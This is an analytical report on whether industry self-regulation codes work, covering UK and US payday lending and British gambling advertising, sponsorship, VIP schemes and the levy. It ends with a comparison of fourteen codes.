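Lenders warned that a strict cap would push people towards illegal lenders. This would be displacement, where a harmful practice moves somewhere the rules don't reach. The FCA looked for it in credit records and in a survey of 1,800 people, including some whom lenders had turned down.

About 60% of people turned down for a payday loan didn't borrow from anyone else. Around 25% went to friends, family or other informal sources, and 15% took out another formal credit product. Of those who used informal sources, 3% said the person they borrowed from lent money for a living. Of everyone turned down, 63% thought the refusal was for the best.

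The FCA concluded that it had no strong evidence of a rise in illegal lending. That's reasonable, but it could have missed a modest rise, because it described people who owe money to loan sharks as hard to reach and reluctant to talk. The CCTA, one of the four trade associations behind the charter, was still raising concerns about borrowers being pushed to illegal lenders in 2026, when it asked the competition authority to drop older rules on doorstep lending.

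Once rollovers were limited, legal lenders began to offer longer loans with several repayments, typically over three or four months. In the year to June 2018, the average borrower took £250 and agreed to pay back £413. That is a cost of £163, whereas a one-month loan of that size used to cost about £62.50. In a sense the lender has written the rollovers into the contract, but the borrower sees the total at the start, pays down the debt along the way, and is less likely to default. The FCA decided that the change wasn't a concern, although it promised to keep watching.

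Lending recovered a little, to 5.4 million loans in the year to June 2018, still about half the 2013 level. The FCA had promised to review the cap again by 2020, but the Credit Research Centre (2026) says that Covid and the rise in the cost of living delayed this. The review began in 2026 and ended early. The FCA's *High-cost short-term credit* explains that the regulator decided in September to skip the data analysis because lenders and consumer groups broadly supported keeping the cap and nobody was pushing hard to change its level.

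FCA's *Information on high-cost short-term credit (HCSTC) loans* (2026) states that the regulator holds no arrears or default figures for loans made in 2024 and 2025, so its data can't show whether defaults have stayed low. The price cap remains, but the competition authority has scrapped a separate 2015 order that required online lenders to appear on price comparison websites and all lenders to give existing customers a summary of their borrowing costs. The order ended on 4 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *UK Revokes 2015 Payday Lending Order After Competition Review* (2026).

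### The free repayment plan that few Americans use

American payday lenders have made a promise similar to the British promise to freeze charges. The trade association INFiN requires its members to offer an extended payment plan, which lets a borrower who can't repay on time pay in instalments at no extra cost. Many states give borrowers a similar right by law.

*Market Snapshot* (2022), from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, shows what a payment plan is worth, using the example of a $300 loan with a $45 fee. A borrower who rolls the loan over every two weeks pays $45 each time, so after four payments they have paid $180 and still owe the full $345. On a payment plan, the borrower makes four payments of $86.25 and owes nothing more. The lender therefore loses $180 in fees over eight weeks if the borrower would otherwise have kept rolling over.

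Sixteen of the 26 states that allowed payday lending had laws on these plans. In 13 of them lenders had to offer one, and in three they could choose. Only a few states publish figures on how many loans end up in a plan:

| State | Loans moved to a free plan | What else happened | Main condition for getting a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida (2021) | 0.4% | 25.8% of borrowers took out ten or more loans in the year | Borrower must enrol in credit counselling |
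| Wisconsin (2021) | 2.0% | Borrowers rolled over 16.4% of loans | One plan in 12 months |
| California (2020) | 3.0% | 18.8% of borrowers took out ten or more loans in the year | Lender chooses whether to offer it |
| Washington (2020) | 13.4% | Borrowers defaulted on 27% of loans | Borrower can ask at any time, as often as needed |

Borrowers in Washington used the plans about 33 times as often as borrowers in Florida. The rules for getting a plan surely explain much of the difference. Americans similarly joined a do-not-call list much faster once they no longer had to mail a letter to sign up. Washington also limits people to eight payday loans a year, so borrowers there can't keep taking out new loans instead of using a plan.

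Some lenders worked around the laws. Colorado used to require a plan after four consecutive loans, and in 2009, 18% of its lenders made customers wait after the third loan, so those customers never reached the fourth. This may have helped some borrowers by breaking the chain of loans. The waiting period that 43% of lenders imposed on customers who had repaid through a plan is harder to defend, because it made the free option less attractive to anyone who expected to borrow again. In 2021 the Bureau reported that its examiners had found lenders offering struggling borrowers a rollover for a fee without telling them about the free plan in their contracts.

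Low use doesn't prove that lenders hid the plans. A borrower with $50 in the bank can afford a $45 rollover today but not an $86.25 instalment, even though the instalment is a much better deal. The Bureau knew of no studies on how many borrowers had heard of the plans.

INFiN's *Statement on the CFPB's Small-Dollar Lending Report* (2022) replied that all its member companies provide the plans unless state law forbids it, and that they explain them fully in contracts and in person. INFiN gave no figures on how many customers take one. The Bureau's figures can't show whether lenders keep the promise either, because they exclude plans offered only under the association's rules, except where a state counts them. They also come from lenders' own reports, which most states don't audit. So nobody has published a measure of whether the voluntary promise works. The closest evidence is from California,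 where the law left the choice to lenders and 40% of them offered a plan in 2020.

Federal law doesn't guarantee a free repayment plan, so in 2026 an American borrower's right to one still depends on the state and on whether the lender belongs to a trade association that requires it. The Bureau issued a national payday lending rule in 2017 and revoked part of it in 2020, including the requirement that lenders check whether borrowers could afford their loans. The surviving part, which limits repeated attempts to take money from a borrower's account, took effect in March 2025, but the Bureau announced that month that enforcing it would not be a priority.

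## Did gambling firms' promises reduce the harm or move it?

Payday lenders mostly broke the promises that would have cost them money. British gambling firms kept a promise that looked just as expensive, to stop advertising on television during live sport. But football fans still see thousands of gambling logos in a weekend, because the promise covered only one of the places where the firms advertise.

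### The whistle-to-whistle ban

The Gambling Act 2005 let bookmakers and online casinos advertise on British television. The industry's own code kept most of their adverts off the air before 9pm, with exceptions for bingo, lotteries and sports programmes. The sports exception was valuable to bookmakers because many people bet on the match they are about to watch.

In August 2019 the industry closed much of this exception. Firms agreed that, before 9pm, they would show no adverts from five minutes before a live event started until five minutes after it ended, a rule known as the whistle-to-whistle ban. Horse and dog racing stayed exempt, as did adverts for bingo and lotteries.

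McGrane, Pryce and colleagues (2024), in *How did the ‘whistle-to-whistle’ ban affect gambling advertising on TV?*, compared 1,049 live football matches, 468 from autumn 2018 and 581 from autumn 2019. They weighted the matches so that both years had a similar mix of channels, days and kick-off times. Then they counted the gambling adverts in each part of the programme:

| Part of the programme | Adverts per programme, 2018 | Change in 2019 |
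|---|---|---|
| Before the match | 1.74 | +0.34 |
| Around kick-off | 0.45 | −0.39 |
| Half-time | 2.43 | −2.18 |
| After the match | 1.21 | −0.01 |
| Whole programme | 5.29 | −2.30 |

Half-time gambling adverts fell by about 90%, and the ones that remained were for bingo and lotteries. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes between the two seasons, but the ban almost certainly caused the drop, because a general fall in gambling advertising would also have reduced adverts after the match, and those didn't fall.

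Some of the adverts moved to before the match, where firms showed an extra 0.34 per programme, or about one for every seven or eight that disappeared from the restricted period. The industry's trade body, the Betting and Gaming Council, had reported a 78% cut across all live sport. McGrane and colleagues put the cut for a whole football programme at about 43%, which left an average of roughly three adverts per match.

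The remaining adverts may also be in the most memorable positions. People tend to remember the start and end of a list better than the middle, and the ban removed the adverts in the middle. McGrane and colleagues raise this possibility but had no data to test it.

Like the American distillers' ban, this one was easy to police and may also have cost bookmakers little, since their half-time adverts probably drew many customers from rival bookmakers.

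### Thousands of logos that don't break the ban

Researchers at the University of Bristol have counted gambling messages over the opening weekend of every Premier League season since 2023. The counts cover live matches, the channel Sky Sports News, the radio station TalkSport, and social media posts by ten big gambling brands. The table combines figures from *New evidence exposes huge scale of gambling marketing* (University of Bristol), *Gambling Marketing and the Premier League* (Rossi, Moradipour and colleagues, 2025) and, for 2026, *Premier League shirt ban leaves gambling exposure largely intact* (Gallagher, 2026).

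| Opening weekend | All messages | Messages in live matches | Live matches | Messages per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10,999 | 6,966 | 6 | 1,161 |
| 2024 | 29,145 | 23,690 | 6 | 3,948 |
| 2025 | 27,440 | 21,815 | 7 | 3,116 |
| 2026 | 15,571 | 11,205 | 7 | 1,601 |

In 2025, 13,262 of the gambling messages in live matches, or 61%, appeared during the whistle-to-whistle periods. This doesn't mean that firms broke the ban, which covers commercials. Commercials made up only about 3% of all gambling messages in the matches. Most of the rest were logos on pitchside boards, shirts and stands, or in the short sponsorship clips that broadcasters show before and after advert breaks.

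The match between Wolves and Manchester City had 5,262 gambling messages, and 91% of them fell in the restricted period. Most were on the electronic boards around the pitch. The same ban applied to the broadcast of Manchester United against Arsenal, but only 13% of the messages in that match fell in the restricted period, because neither club had a gambling company as its main sponsor.

Rossi and colleagues call the ban ineffective, which is fair if it was meant to reduce the gambling marketing people see during matches. Their suggestion that it has shifted marketing into the restricted periods goes too far. Messages in those periods rose by 32% between 2024 and 2025, but the ban had been in force since 2019, so it doesn't explain a sudden rise six years later. A more likely cause is that more brands were buying space, as the number of gambling brands in the live matches rose from 31 to 44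 in a year.

Betano was one of the fastest-growing brands, going from 5% of the messages in live matches in 2024 to 27% in 2025. It doesn't belong to the Betting and Gaming Council, so the ban doesn't bind it. Most of its exposure came from advertising on boards and stands, which council members can also buy, but it could in principle buy the half-time slots that the members gave up.

### How much should anyone trust the counts?

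The Betting and Gaming Council has rejected Bristol's research as flawed, and it's right to be suspicious of the totals. The researchers count every logo visible in a camera shot as a separate message. Bet365's sponsorship clip is set in a virtual stadium that often contains 128 Bet365 logos, so a clip lasting a few seconds can add 128 messages, while a 30-second commercial urging people to bet might add only one or two. About 43 showings of the Bet365 clip would account for every sponsorship-clip message in the 2025 matches.

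The total also depends heavily on which teams are playing. Liverpool's match against Bournemouth had 422 messages, less than a tenth as many as the Wolves match. With only six or seven matches a year, a different set of matches could change the total by thousands.

Time on screen is probably a better measure than message counts. The number of gambling messages in live matches nearly halved between 2025 and 2026, but the share of live coverage with at least one visible fell only from 22% to just under 20%. Most of the apparent improvement therefore seems to come from fewer logos appearing at once. The 2024 peak may also have been exaggerated by logos appearing together, since sponsorship clips were the most common format that year.

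The industry's other reply is that seeing a logo isn't the same as being harmed. McGrane and colleagues accept that the evidence linking advertising to harm is mostly indirect. Studies find that people who see more gambling adverts spend more and feel stronger urges to gamble, and that the effect is greatest among people already at higher risk. But people who gamble a lot probably also see more gambling adverts, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Still, firms wouldn't pay for the boards if they thought the logos had no effect on where or how much people bet.

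### Off the shirt front and onto the sleeve

Four Premier League clubs had gambling sponsors in 2007/08, and 11 did in 2025/26, according to SBC News (2026). In 2023 the clubs agreed to take gambling companies off the front of their matchday shirts. They did so after talks with the government, which was then reviewing the gambling laws, according to MediaWrites. They gave themselves until the end of the 2025/26 season, and could honour existing deals and sign new ones in the meantime.

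Gambling logos disappeared from shirt fronts when the ban took effect in summer 2026. The clubs that sell the space made this promise, not the gambling firms that buy it. It was easier to keep because nobody can hide a shirt sponsor, and because a club that leaves the Premier League loses its main source of income, whereas a chemical company can leave its trade association.

The clubs also found other buyers, and total income from shirt fronts rose by 8%. Crystal Palace replaced the betting brand NET88 with Temporal, an American AI company. *Premier League shirt reset opens door to finance tech and AI brands* (Brown, 2026) reports an estimate that shirt fronts at clubs outside the biggest six now bring in around £9m a year on average, up from £3.4m a decade earlier.

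The promise did cost some clubs money. Sportcal found that the value of the shirt front had fallen at five clubs, by an average of 25.6%, and by 32.3% at Bournemouth. Sunderland had not announced a sponsor. Income might also have risen by more than 8% if bookmakers had still been bidding. But the group was still better off than the year before, which made the promise much easier to keep than if it had cut the group's income by a quarter.

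Removing gambling sponsors from shirt fronts had a small effect on what viewers see. Bristol's 2026 review, as Gallagher reports it, estimates that the change cut gambling messages in live matches by 10.5%, close to the 9.7% share that Rossi and colleagues had found on shirt fronts a year earlier. The review attributes much of the wider fall in 2026 to broadcasters showing fewer sponsorship clips.

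Gambling logos on sleeves and training kits rose by 362%, but from a small base. Sleeves carried 0.8% of the messages in the 2025 matches, or about 175, so a 362% increase would add about 630. Shirt fronts had carried about 2,100. The comparison is rough because the 362% also includes training kits, but the extra logos on other clothing probably replaced less than half of what the ban removed.

Most gambling marketing stayed where it was. Pitchside advertising, which the ban never covered, made up 72% of the messages in the 2026 matches. Four clubs that had a gambling company on the front of the shirt in 2025/26 now have one on the sleeve, according to Sportcal, and gambling has become the most common type of sleeve sponsor.

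University of Glasgow's *Football's front-of-shirt sponsorship ban not enough to reduce gambling marketing exposure* (2026) gives another reason to expect little from the ban. Manchester United, Manchester City, Arsenal, Chelsea and Liverpool have never had a gambling company on the front of their shirts, but together they made 91 partnerships with gambling companies over 26 years. More than 80% of these partnerships included offers to fans, such as exclusive odds and competitions.

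### Sponsors without a licence

In 2024 the Premier League and other football bodies adopted a further code for gambling sponsorship, which the Betting and Gaming Council helped to write. Under the code, clubs should limit how far sponsorship reaches children, include a "reasonable and proportionate" share of safer gambling messages, and generally promote firms that take British customers only if those firms are licensed in Britain.

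Vague words like "reasonable and proportionate" make the code hard to break. Rossi and colleagues found safer gambling messages in 12% of the separate appearances of gambling brands in the 2025 matches, down from 18% a year earlier. The industry has a 20% target for its adverts, but the football code contains no number, so a club could argue that 12% was proportionate.

The rule on licences was clearer, but problems with it appeared almost at once. Several overseas brands had been using the British licence of TGP Europe. The Gambling Commission, which licenses British gambling firms, fined TGP Europe £3.3m for breaching its rules, and the company gave up its licence in 2025. Some of the brands kept advertising in stadiums. Bristol found no messages from unlicensed brands in the 2024 matches and 1,876 in 2025, or 8.6% of the total.

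The problem seems to have grown since then. Eleven of the 20 Premier League clubs now have an unlicensed gambling sponsor, according to Entain, the licensed company that owns Ladbrokes and Coral (Tupikova, 2026). Its chief executive, Stella David, wants the government to bring in its promised ban on such deals immediately, "even if that means clubs ordering new kit mid-season". Entain would benefit from the removal of unlicensed rivals, but that doesn't make its count wrong. AT&T also had an interest in the cases it brought against T-Mobile, though Entain is asking for a law instead of a ruling. In July 2026 the government was consulting on the ban (House of Lords Library, 2026).

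### Adverts disguised as jokes

Social media lets gambling firms reach football fans without buying a pitchside board or a TV commercial. Some of their posts are ordinary adverts with odds, a free bet and a link. Others are jokes, polls and comments on the match, which marketers call content marketing. These posts don't mention betting, but they spread the brand's name when people share them.

Rossi and colleagues collected 486 unpaid posts by the ten brands on X over the opening weekend of 2025 and compared the two types:

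| | Content marketing | Ordinary adverts |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 280 | 206 |
| Average views | 112,632 | 13,675 |
| Post includes odds | 0% | 38% |
| Post includes a safer gambling message | 25% | 89% |
| Not clearly identifiable as an advert | 70% | 4% |

The average content post got about eight times as many views as the average ordinary advert. One of the most successful, a Sky Bet post with a poll, got 3.1 million views. Two others, which Paddy Power posted during live matches, each got at least 650,000.

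The same ten firms put a safer gambling message on 89% of their ordinary adverts but only 25% of their content posts. They know how to add the message. A warning about addiction barely weakens a post that already offers a free bet, but it spoils a post that is meant to be a joke, much as an "Ad" label spoils an influencer's recommendation.

British rules require adverts to be obviously identifiable as adverts, and Rossi and colleagues judge that 196 of the 280 content posts broke this rule. The ASA disagrees, arguing that people can generally recognise posts on a brand's own account as advertising. It also told the researchers that three of the most popular posts were outside its remit because they weren't directly connected with selling anything.

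The ASA has a point about the best-known brands, since few British football fans who see a Paddy Power post think it comes from a neutral observer. But in an experiment by Bristol's researchers with over 650 people, neither children nor adults could reliably tell that gambling content posts were adverts. Even users who recognise a post as advertising may not know what the company sells, since Britain has over 1,800 licensed gambling brands and many have names that don't suggest betting.

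For years this argument hardly mattered, because the ASA had no power over most of the posts. Eight of the ten brands had registered offices abroad, mainly in Malta and Gibraltar, which put their unpaid posts, 371 of the 486, outside its remit. The ASA closed this loophole on 1 September 2025, two weeks after the posts went up.

There are some signs of improvement. The number of content posts that Bristol judged not clearly identifiable as adverts fell from about 360 in 2023 to 196 in 2025. The 2025 sample also contained no unpaid posts with strong appeal to children, down from around 7% a year earlier. But content marketing appeared among the firms' paid adverts for the first time, making up 9% of them.

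### Ministers turn down an advertising ban

In September 2026 the House of Lords Liaison Committee recommended a comprehensive ban on gambling advertising in *Gambling Harm—Time for Action* (2026), and admitted that this would shrink the industry. It described the existing rules as partly self-regulatory and insufficient. Bjoerck's *Industry challenges the evidence behind the Lords' call* (2026) reports that the industry disputed the committee's data and timing, and warned that people would move to illegal sites.

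The argument that restrictions push customers to illegal sellers is stronger for gambling than it was for payday loans, where the regulator found little sign of people turning to loan sharks. A gambler can reach an unlicensed website in seconds, and several Premier League clubs are advertising such sites. But the argument is stronger against strict limits on betting than against limits on adverts, which would still let licensed firms take bets as before.

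*UK rejects Lords' call for gambling ad ban* (Bjoerck, 2026) reports that the government rejected the ban in November but agreed to close a legal gap that limits ministers' power over online gambling adverts. Firms therefore know that a comprehensive ban is unlikely for now, so they have less to lose by ignoring the spirit of their codes.

### The customers who lose the most

Advertising brings in customers, but a large part of a gambling firm's income comes from the few who lose a lot. Firms have long used VIP schemes to keep them, offering bonuses, gifts, free tickets and a personal manager who contacts them if they stop betting.

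Suppose a firm has 1,000 customers: 980 who lose £100 a year each, and 20 VIPs who lose £10,000 each. The firm takes £298,000 a year, two-thirds of it from the VIPs. If it checked the VIPs' finances and found that five of them couldn't afford their losses, dropping those five would cost it £50,000 a year, which is 17% of its income from 0.5% of its customers. A promise to look after vulnerable VIPs is therefore far more expensive than a promise to stop showing half-time adverts.

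The most quoted figure on VIP schemes is that 2% of customers provided 83% of deposits. It came from a Gambling Commission document that became public in early 2020, but it covers only one unnamed company and measures deposits rather than losses.

For example, a VIP who deposits £1,000 every week and withdraws £900 of it deposits £52,000 over a year and loses £5,200. Someone who deposits £10 a week and loses it all deposits and loses £520. The VIP has deposited 100 times as much but lost only ten times as much. VIPs' share of the company's income was probably lower than 83%, perhaps much lower.

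Another common figure is that 60% of the industry's profits come from the 5% of customers who are problem gamblers or at risk of becoming so. Westminster Brief's *Gambling* records an MP attributing the 60% to an earlier Lords committee. The 60% isn't comparable with the VIP figure, because many problem gamblers aren't in VIP schemes and some VIPs are just rich. But there is little doubt that the industry is, as the Liaison Committee concluded in 2026, "particularly reliant on a small proportion" of customers who spend more.

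In January 2020 the Gambling Commission told the industry to clean up its VIP schemes or face tougher action. The industry drew up a code within months. Firms would keep people under 25 out of the schemes, check that customers could afford their spending and weren't showing signs of harm before making them VIPs, and put a senior manager in charge.

From the end of October 2020, the Commission made similar checks a condition of firms' licences. Firms also had to verify a customer's occupation and the source of their money, and keep checking for signs of harm. A firm that broke these rules could be fined or lose its right to operate, while breaking the industry code risked some embarrassment with its trade body.

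The government's 2023 white paper on gambling reported that the number of customers in VIP schemes had fallen by about 90%. The code and the licence rules came so close together that nobody can say how much each contributed. The industry wrote the code because it was threatened with rules, so the code's success would be weak evidence of what firms do without that threat.

A 90% drop in VIPs doesn't mean that harm fell by 90%, because a firm can remove a customer from its VIP list and continue to take their bets. Customers can also lose money quickly without a VIP manager. In 2023 the Gambling Commission announced that William Hill's owner would pay £19.2m for failures that included letting a new customer spend £23,000 in 20 minutes without any checks.

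The Commission has since moved from regulating the schemes to checking customers' finances. In July 2026 it confirmed that it would introduce financial risk assessments for high-spending online gamblers in stages (Dawson, 2026, *Gambling Commission confirms introduction of financial risk assessments*). Its acting chief executive defended the decision in a letter to MPs, saying that high-spending customers are two to five times as likely to be in debt management (summarised in Beyond the Vote, 2026, *Letter from the Acting Chief Executive of the Gambling Commission*). The horse racing industry, which depends on betting, complained about how the Commission had consulted it. The regulator therefore still thought in 2026 that it had to identify for itself which high spenders were in financial trouble.

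### Donations and a levy

Gambling firms also promised to pay for research into gambling harm and for treatment. Their licences used to require an annual contribution without setting an amount, so a firm could comply with a token donation. The chemical industry's code had the same weakness.

In 2019 the biggest firms promised to raise their donations from 0.1% to 1% of their gambling income. In 2023/24 the voluntary system raised £49.5m. Four firms gave 94% of it, about £46.5m, and the rest of the industry gave about £3m.

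The four firms were the largest, so they would have paid most of the money under any fair formula, but their market share was far below 94%. This is the clearest case of free riding among the British gambling codes. The big firms probably kept paying because they had the most to lose if the arrangement collapsed, as Lenox suspected of the big firms in the chemical industry.

A compulsory levy replaced the donations in April 2025. Online firms now pay 1.1% of the money they keep after paying out winnings, and most other types of gambling business pay a lower rate. The levy raised just under £120m in its first year, about 2.4 times as much as the donations had in 2023/24. A big online firm that was already giving 1% pays little more under the levy, so most of the increase presumably came from firms that had been giving less.

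The levy also takes control of the money away from the firms that pay it. The government now sends half to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research, and a company can't reduce its payment because it dislikes the results. Under the voluntary system it could, although that system still funded some findings critical of the industry. GambleAware, the charity that received most of the donations, funded Bristol's 2024 count, according to the BBC's *29,000 gambling ads in Premier League weekend, says research*, and the researchers called the industry's self-regulation "tokenistic".

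The change had drawbacks. GambleAware closed on 31 March 2026. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Anna Hargrave, Chief Executive, GambleAware* (2026) summarises Hargrave's warning to MPs about slow funding decisions, a fragmented system and a lack of clinical coordination. Some people may have found it harder to get treatment during the handover, even though there was more money to pay for it.

### The American code

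American sports betting grew quickly after 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that had stopped most states from legalising it. In 2019 the American Gaming Association, the casino industry's trade body, published a marketing code for sports betting. Members promised not to aim adverts at people below the legal betting age and to include a responsible gambling message where practical.

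The association tightened the code in 2023, barring members from describing bets as "risk free" and from making deals with universities to promote betting to students. British advertisers have found that dropping a slogan costs little. The university ban probably cost members more, because it closed off a way to reach new customers at an age when many start betting. But the association doesn't license firms and can't fine members that break the code. State regulators can fine them where similar rules are state law.

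Bristol's researchers also audited more than 1,600 social media posts that four big American sports-betting brands made over one week, and found that about three-quarters had no responsible gambling message. The sample is narrow, and firms could argue that the words "where practical" excuse some of the omissions. That argument is weak on social media, where a helpline number takes up one line.

Adding that line is free and takes up no space, so a firm that leaves it out probably does so because of its effect on the post. The British posts fit this explanation. Firms included the message in nearly nine out of ten obvious adverts, but in a quarter of the posts that worked better if nobody noticed they were adverts.

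## What separates the codes that held from those that failed?

British gambling firms stopped showing betting adverts at half-time, but the same firms leave the safer gambling message off most of the jokes they publish. Differences in honesty between firms therefore can't be the whole explanation. Whether a firm keeps a promise probably depends more on what the promise requires and what happens if the firm breaks it.

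The cases from the four industries suggest seven conditions that help a code:

- Cheap: obeying the rule costs firms only a small share of their revenue.
- Visible: outsiders can see when a firm breaks it.
- Penalty: somebody can punish a firm hard enough to matter.
- Covers rivals: firms outside the code can't take business from firms inside it.
- Law: a law backs the code, or will probably follow if the code fails.
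- No way round: firms can't make the same money in a channel or form that the code leaves out.
- Fixed words: somebody outside the trade decides what the rule's words mean, or the words leave nothing to decide.

Andrew King, who studied Responsible Care with Lenox, argues in Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* that codes need credible sanctions, sophisticated stakeholders, transparency and third-party verification. These all help to catch and punish firms that break them. His list leaves out how much it costs a firm to keep its promise and whether the firm can get around it, which seem to matter at least as much.

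In the table, a "yes" under any condition counts in the code's favour. The first six codes come from advertising, the next two from direct marketing, the next two from payday lending and the last four from gambling.

| Code | Cheap | Visible | Penalty | Covers rivals | Law | No way round | Fixed words | Compliance | Effect | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK rulings on misleading adverts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Part | Yes | Part | Since 1961 |
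| Influencers' "Ad" labels | No | No | No | Yes | Part | Yes | Part | Part | Part | In force |
| Distillers' ban on broadcast adverts | Yes | Yes | Part | No | Part | No | Yes | Yes | Part | Ended 1996 |
| American TV stations' limits on adverts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Part | Yes | Yes | Likely | Likely | Ended 1982 |
| Cigarette advertising code | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | In name only |
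| Pledges on food adverts to children | Part | Yes | No | No | Part | No | No | Yes | Part | Since 2007 |
| Telemarketers' opt-out list | Yes | Part | No | No | Part | No | No | Part | No | Law took over |
| Opt-outs from online tracking | Yes | No | No | No | Part | No | No | Yes | No | Since 2000 |
| Payday lenders: explain the cost | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Law took over |
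| Payday lenders: freeze charges | No | Part | No | Part | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Law took over |
| No gambling adverts during live sport | Yes | Yes | No | Part | Part | No | Yes | Yes | Part | Since 2019 |
| No gambling logos on shirt fronts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Part | Since 2026 |
| Gambling VIP schemes | No | No | Part | Part | Yes | No | Part | Unclear | Unclear | Law took over |
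| Gambling firms' donations | Part | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Part | Part | Part | Law took over |

These scores are judgements. Hardly anyone measured what a promise cost firms, and knowing that they kept it makes it easy to assume it cost little. The table can help to spot patterns, but 14 hand-scored cases can't prove much.

### Firms keep cheap promises

Eight of the 14 promises were cheap, and firms kept or probably kept seven of them. Firms did not clearly keep any of the four expensive promises.

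Penalties seem to matter less than you'd expect. Firms obeyed all three codes that had a serious penalty, but they also obeyed three with no real penalty: the food pledges, the tracking opt-outs and the ban on gambling adverts during live sport. Cheap promises don't need much enforcement. No expensive promise in the table had a clearly serious penalty, so although expensive promises surely need strong enforcement, the table doesn't show whether a trade could provide it by itself.

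The payday lenders' charter allows a good comparison between promises, because the same lenders made them all at the same time, with the same weak penalties. Most customers got a clear explanation of the cost, but few of those in difficulty got an offer to freeze their charges. But the law already required the explanation, so the two promises differ in legal backing as well as expense.

Comparing gambling posts on social media avoids that problem. The British firms that Rossi and colleagues studied put a safer gambling message on most of their obvious adverts but few of their jokes, although the platform, the weekend and the regulator were the same for both. The main difference is that the message spoils a joke more than it spoils an advert. A firm could argue that a joke isn't an advert and doesn't need the message, but it would be choosing the definition that makes it the most money.

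American gambling firms behave similarly. *Regulatory Whack-a-mole* (Torrance, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and reports on limits to gambling marketing. It describes research in which most of the American firms' unpaid posts broke the trade association's code, while their paid adverts followed every rule the researchers checked. Torrance and colleagues suggest that the enforcement attached to paid adverts may explain this. That's plausible, since a platform can refuse to sell space to an advertiser. But enforcement of paid adverts can't explain the British gap, because both kinds of British post were unpaid.

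### A way round makes a code easier to keep and less useful

Six of the eight codes that firms obeyed or probably obeyed left them another way to make the money, which is probably part of why they obeyed. The distillers could still advertise in magazines, and clubs that took a bookmaker's logo off the shirt front could put it on the sleeve.

Codes that left companies no way round them tended to fail. A payday lender can't freeze a struggling customer's charges and still collect them, and lenders mostly broke their promise to freeze them. The only code with no way round it that probably held was the American broadcasters' limit on advertising time. It likely raised the price of adverts, which was good for the stations, and the government took them to court over it.

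Half-time adverts and pitchside boards show how much a code's scope matters. The same firms used both to reach the same fans during the same matches, but half-time adverts almost disappeared while the boards, which the ban never covered, stayed. Torrance and colleagues cite an analysis from before the ban in which 77% of gambling marketing already appeared within the coverage of the game itself, so the firms had given up a fairly small part of their marketing. At the 2022 World Cup, about 81% of the gambling adverts ran before the match and 16% after it.

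Making the ban compulsory would probably not have prevented this. Australia made almost the same rule compulsory in March 2018, prohibiting gambling adverts on television and radio from five minutes before live sport until five minutes after it, between 5am and 8:30pm. Studies reviewed by Torrance and colleagues found that marketing moved into general programmes and social media there too. In one survey of 11- to 17-year-olds, 84% carried on watching sport after the 8:30pm cut-off.

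### What a law adds

The gambling levy made a promise compulsory, and this clearly helped. The biggest online firms pay about the same rate as they had promised to give, but the total more than doubled, probably because firms that had been giving little now have to pay too. A levy also has no loopholes and needs little defining, because compliance depends only on whether a firm has paid its percentage. The Australian ban also had legal force, but it didn't cover most of the places where firms could advertise.

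So a law can deal with free riders and weak penalties, but it doesn't help with a rule that covers too little.

The threat of a law is less useful than an actual law. Cigarette companies faced about the most serious threat of any trade in the table and wrote a code in response, but they didn't follow it, and their record is one of the worst. Short and Toffel found something similar in American factories and concluded that self-regulation "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

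How long a code lasted doesn't correspond closely to its other results. The tracking opt-outs have lasted since 2000 without stopping much tracking, while the distillers kept their ban for decades and then dropped it. Five of the 14 codes were being phased out once a law covered the same issues, which is little reason to think worse of the better ones.

### Reasons to distrust the pattern

Codes tend to appear where problems are already worst, which can make them look harmful. *Effectiveness of advertising complaint mechanisms in South Africa* mentions a global comparison in which children in countries with advertising codes saw more unhealthy food adverts than children in countries with no rules.

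Suppose children in one country see ten junk food adverts a day, and the number falls to eight after the industry adopts a code. Children in the country next door, which has no code, see four. The code cut advertising by a fifth, but comparing the two countries makes it seem to have doubled it. Comparisons of chemical firms had the same problem, because the firms that joined Responsible Care were dirtier to begin with. Comparing the same firms or places before and after a code helps, but most studies of codes can't do much more than that.

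Critics and trade bodies also measure different things, so they can disagree without either of them lying. RSPB's *Using regulation as a last resort* (2015), a review by a British conservation charity, has a neat example. Half of the firms in an industry join a scheme to cut pollution by 20%. Of those, 80% hit the target and the rest do nothing. The industry's total cut is:

50% × 80% × 20% = 8%

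The trade body can truthfully announce that 80% of its members complied even though the industry achieved less than half of what the government wanted. In a real case from the review, a group of multinational food companies made marketing pledges. Monitors hired by the group found that members complied more than 90% of the time, but children saw only slightly fewer adverts for unhealthy products.

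The table may make codes look worse than they are, because it includes only codes that someone documented well, often after a scandal, a lawsuit or a new law. Codes that work without trouble are less likely to prompt an inquiry. The OECD's *Industry Self Regulation* has the opposite bias. It draws on 23 case studies, most of which nobody had independently evaluated, and it leaves out areas where self-regulation hadn't worked.

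Some evidence goes against the advice to punish violations more harshly. Swedish drug companies broke their industry code by running misleading adverts, and *Misleading Advertising for Antidepressants in Sweden* found that raising the fines didn't reduce the number of violations. The study still counted low fines among the causes of failure, along with lax oversight and slow rulings. The most likely explanation is that the fines were still too small to deter companies after the increase.

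### What the larger reviews found

The RSPB review is a useful check because it covers 161 voluntary schemes, mostly environmental ones. It scored each scheme as low, medium or high on whether firms met the targets, how ambitious the targets were and how many firms took part. About 82% of the schemes scored low on at least one of these measures. Low ambition was the most common weakness, found in 78% of the schemes assessed for it. The non-environmental schemes, which are closer to consumer codes, did worse, with 92% scoring low on at least one measure.

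Schemes did better when a law or tax supported them, or when the government was credibly threatening one. Of those schemes, 34% had no low scores on any measure, compared with 8% of the rest. But about two-thirds of the schemes with a law, tax or threat behind them still scored low on at least one measure.

RSPB, which produced this evidence, campaigns for strong environmental law, so it isn't neutral. It had information about laws and threats for only 39% of the schemes, and it grouped the rest with schemes that faced no legal pressure. It could score fewer than a fifth of the schemes on all three tests, and it mostly couldn't tell whether a scheme had caused the changes it recorded. The review describes its result on legal pressure as indicative only.

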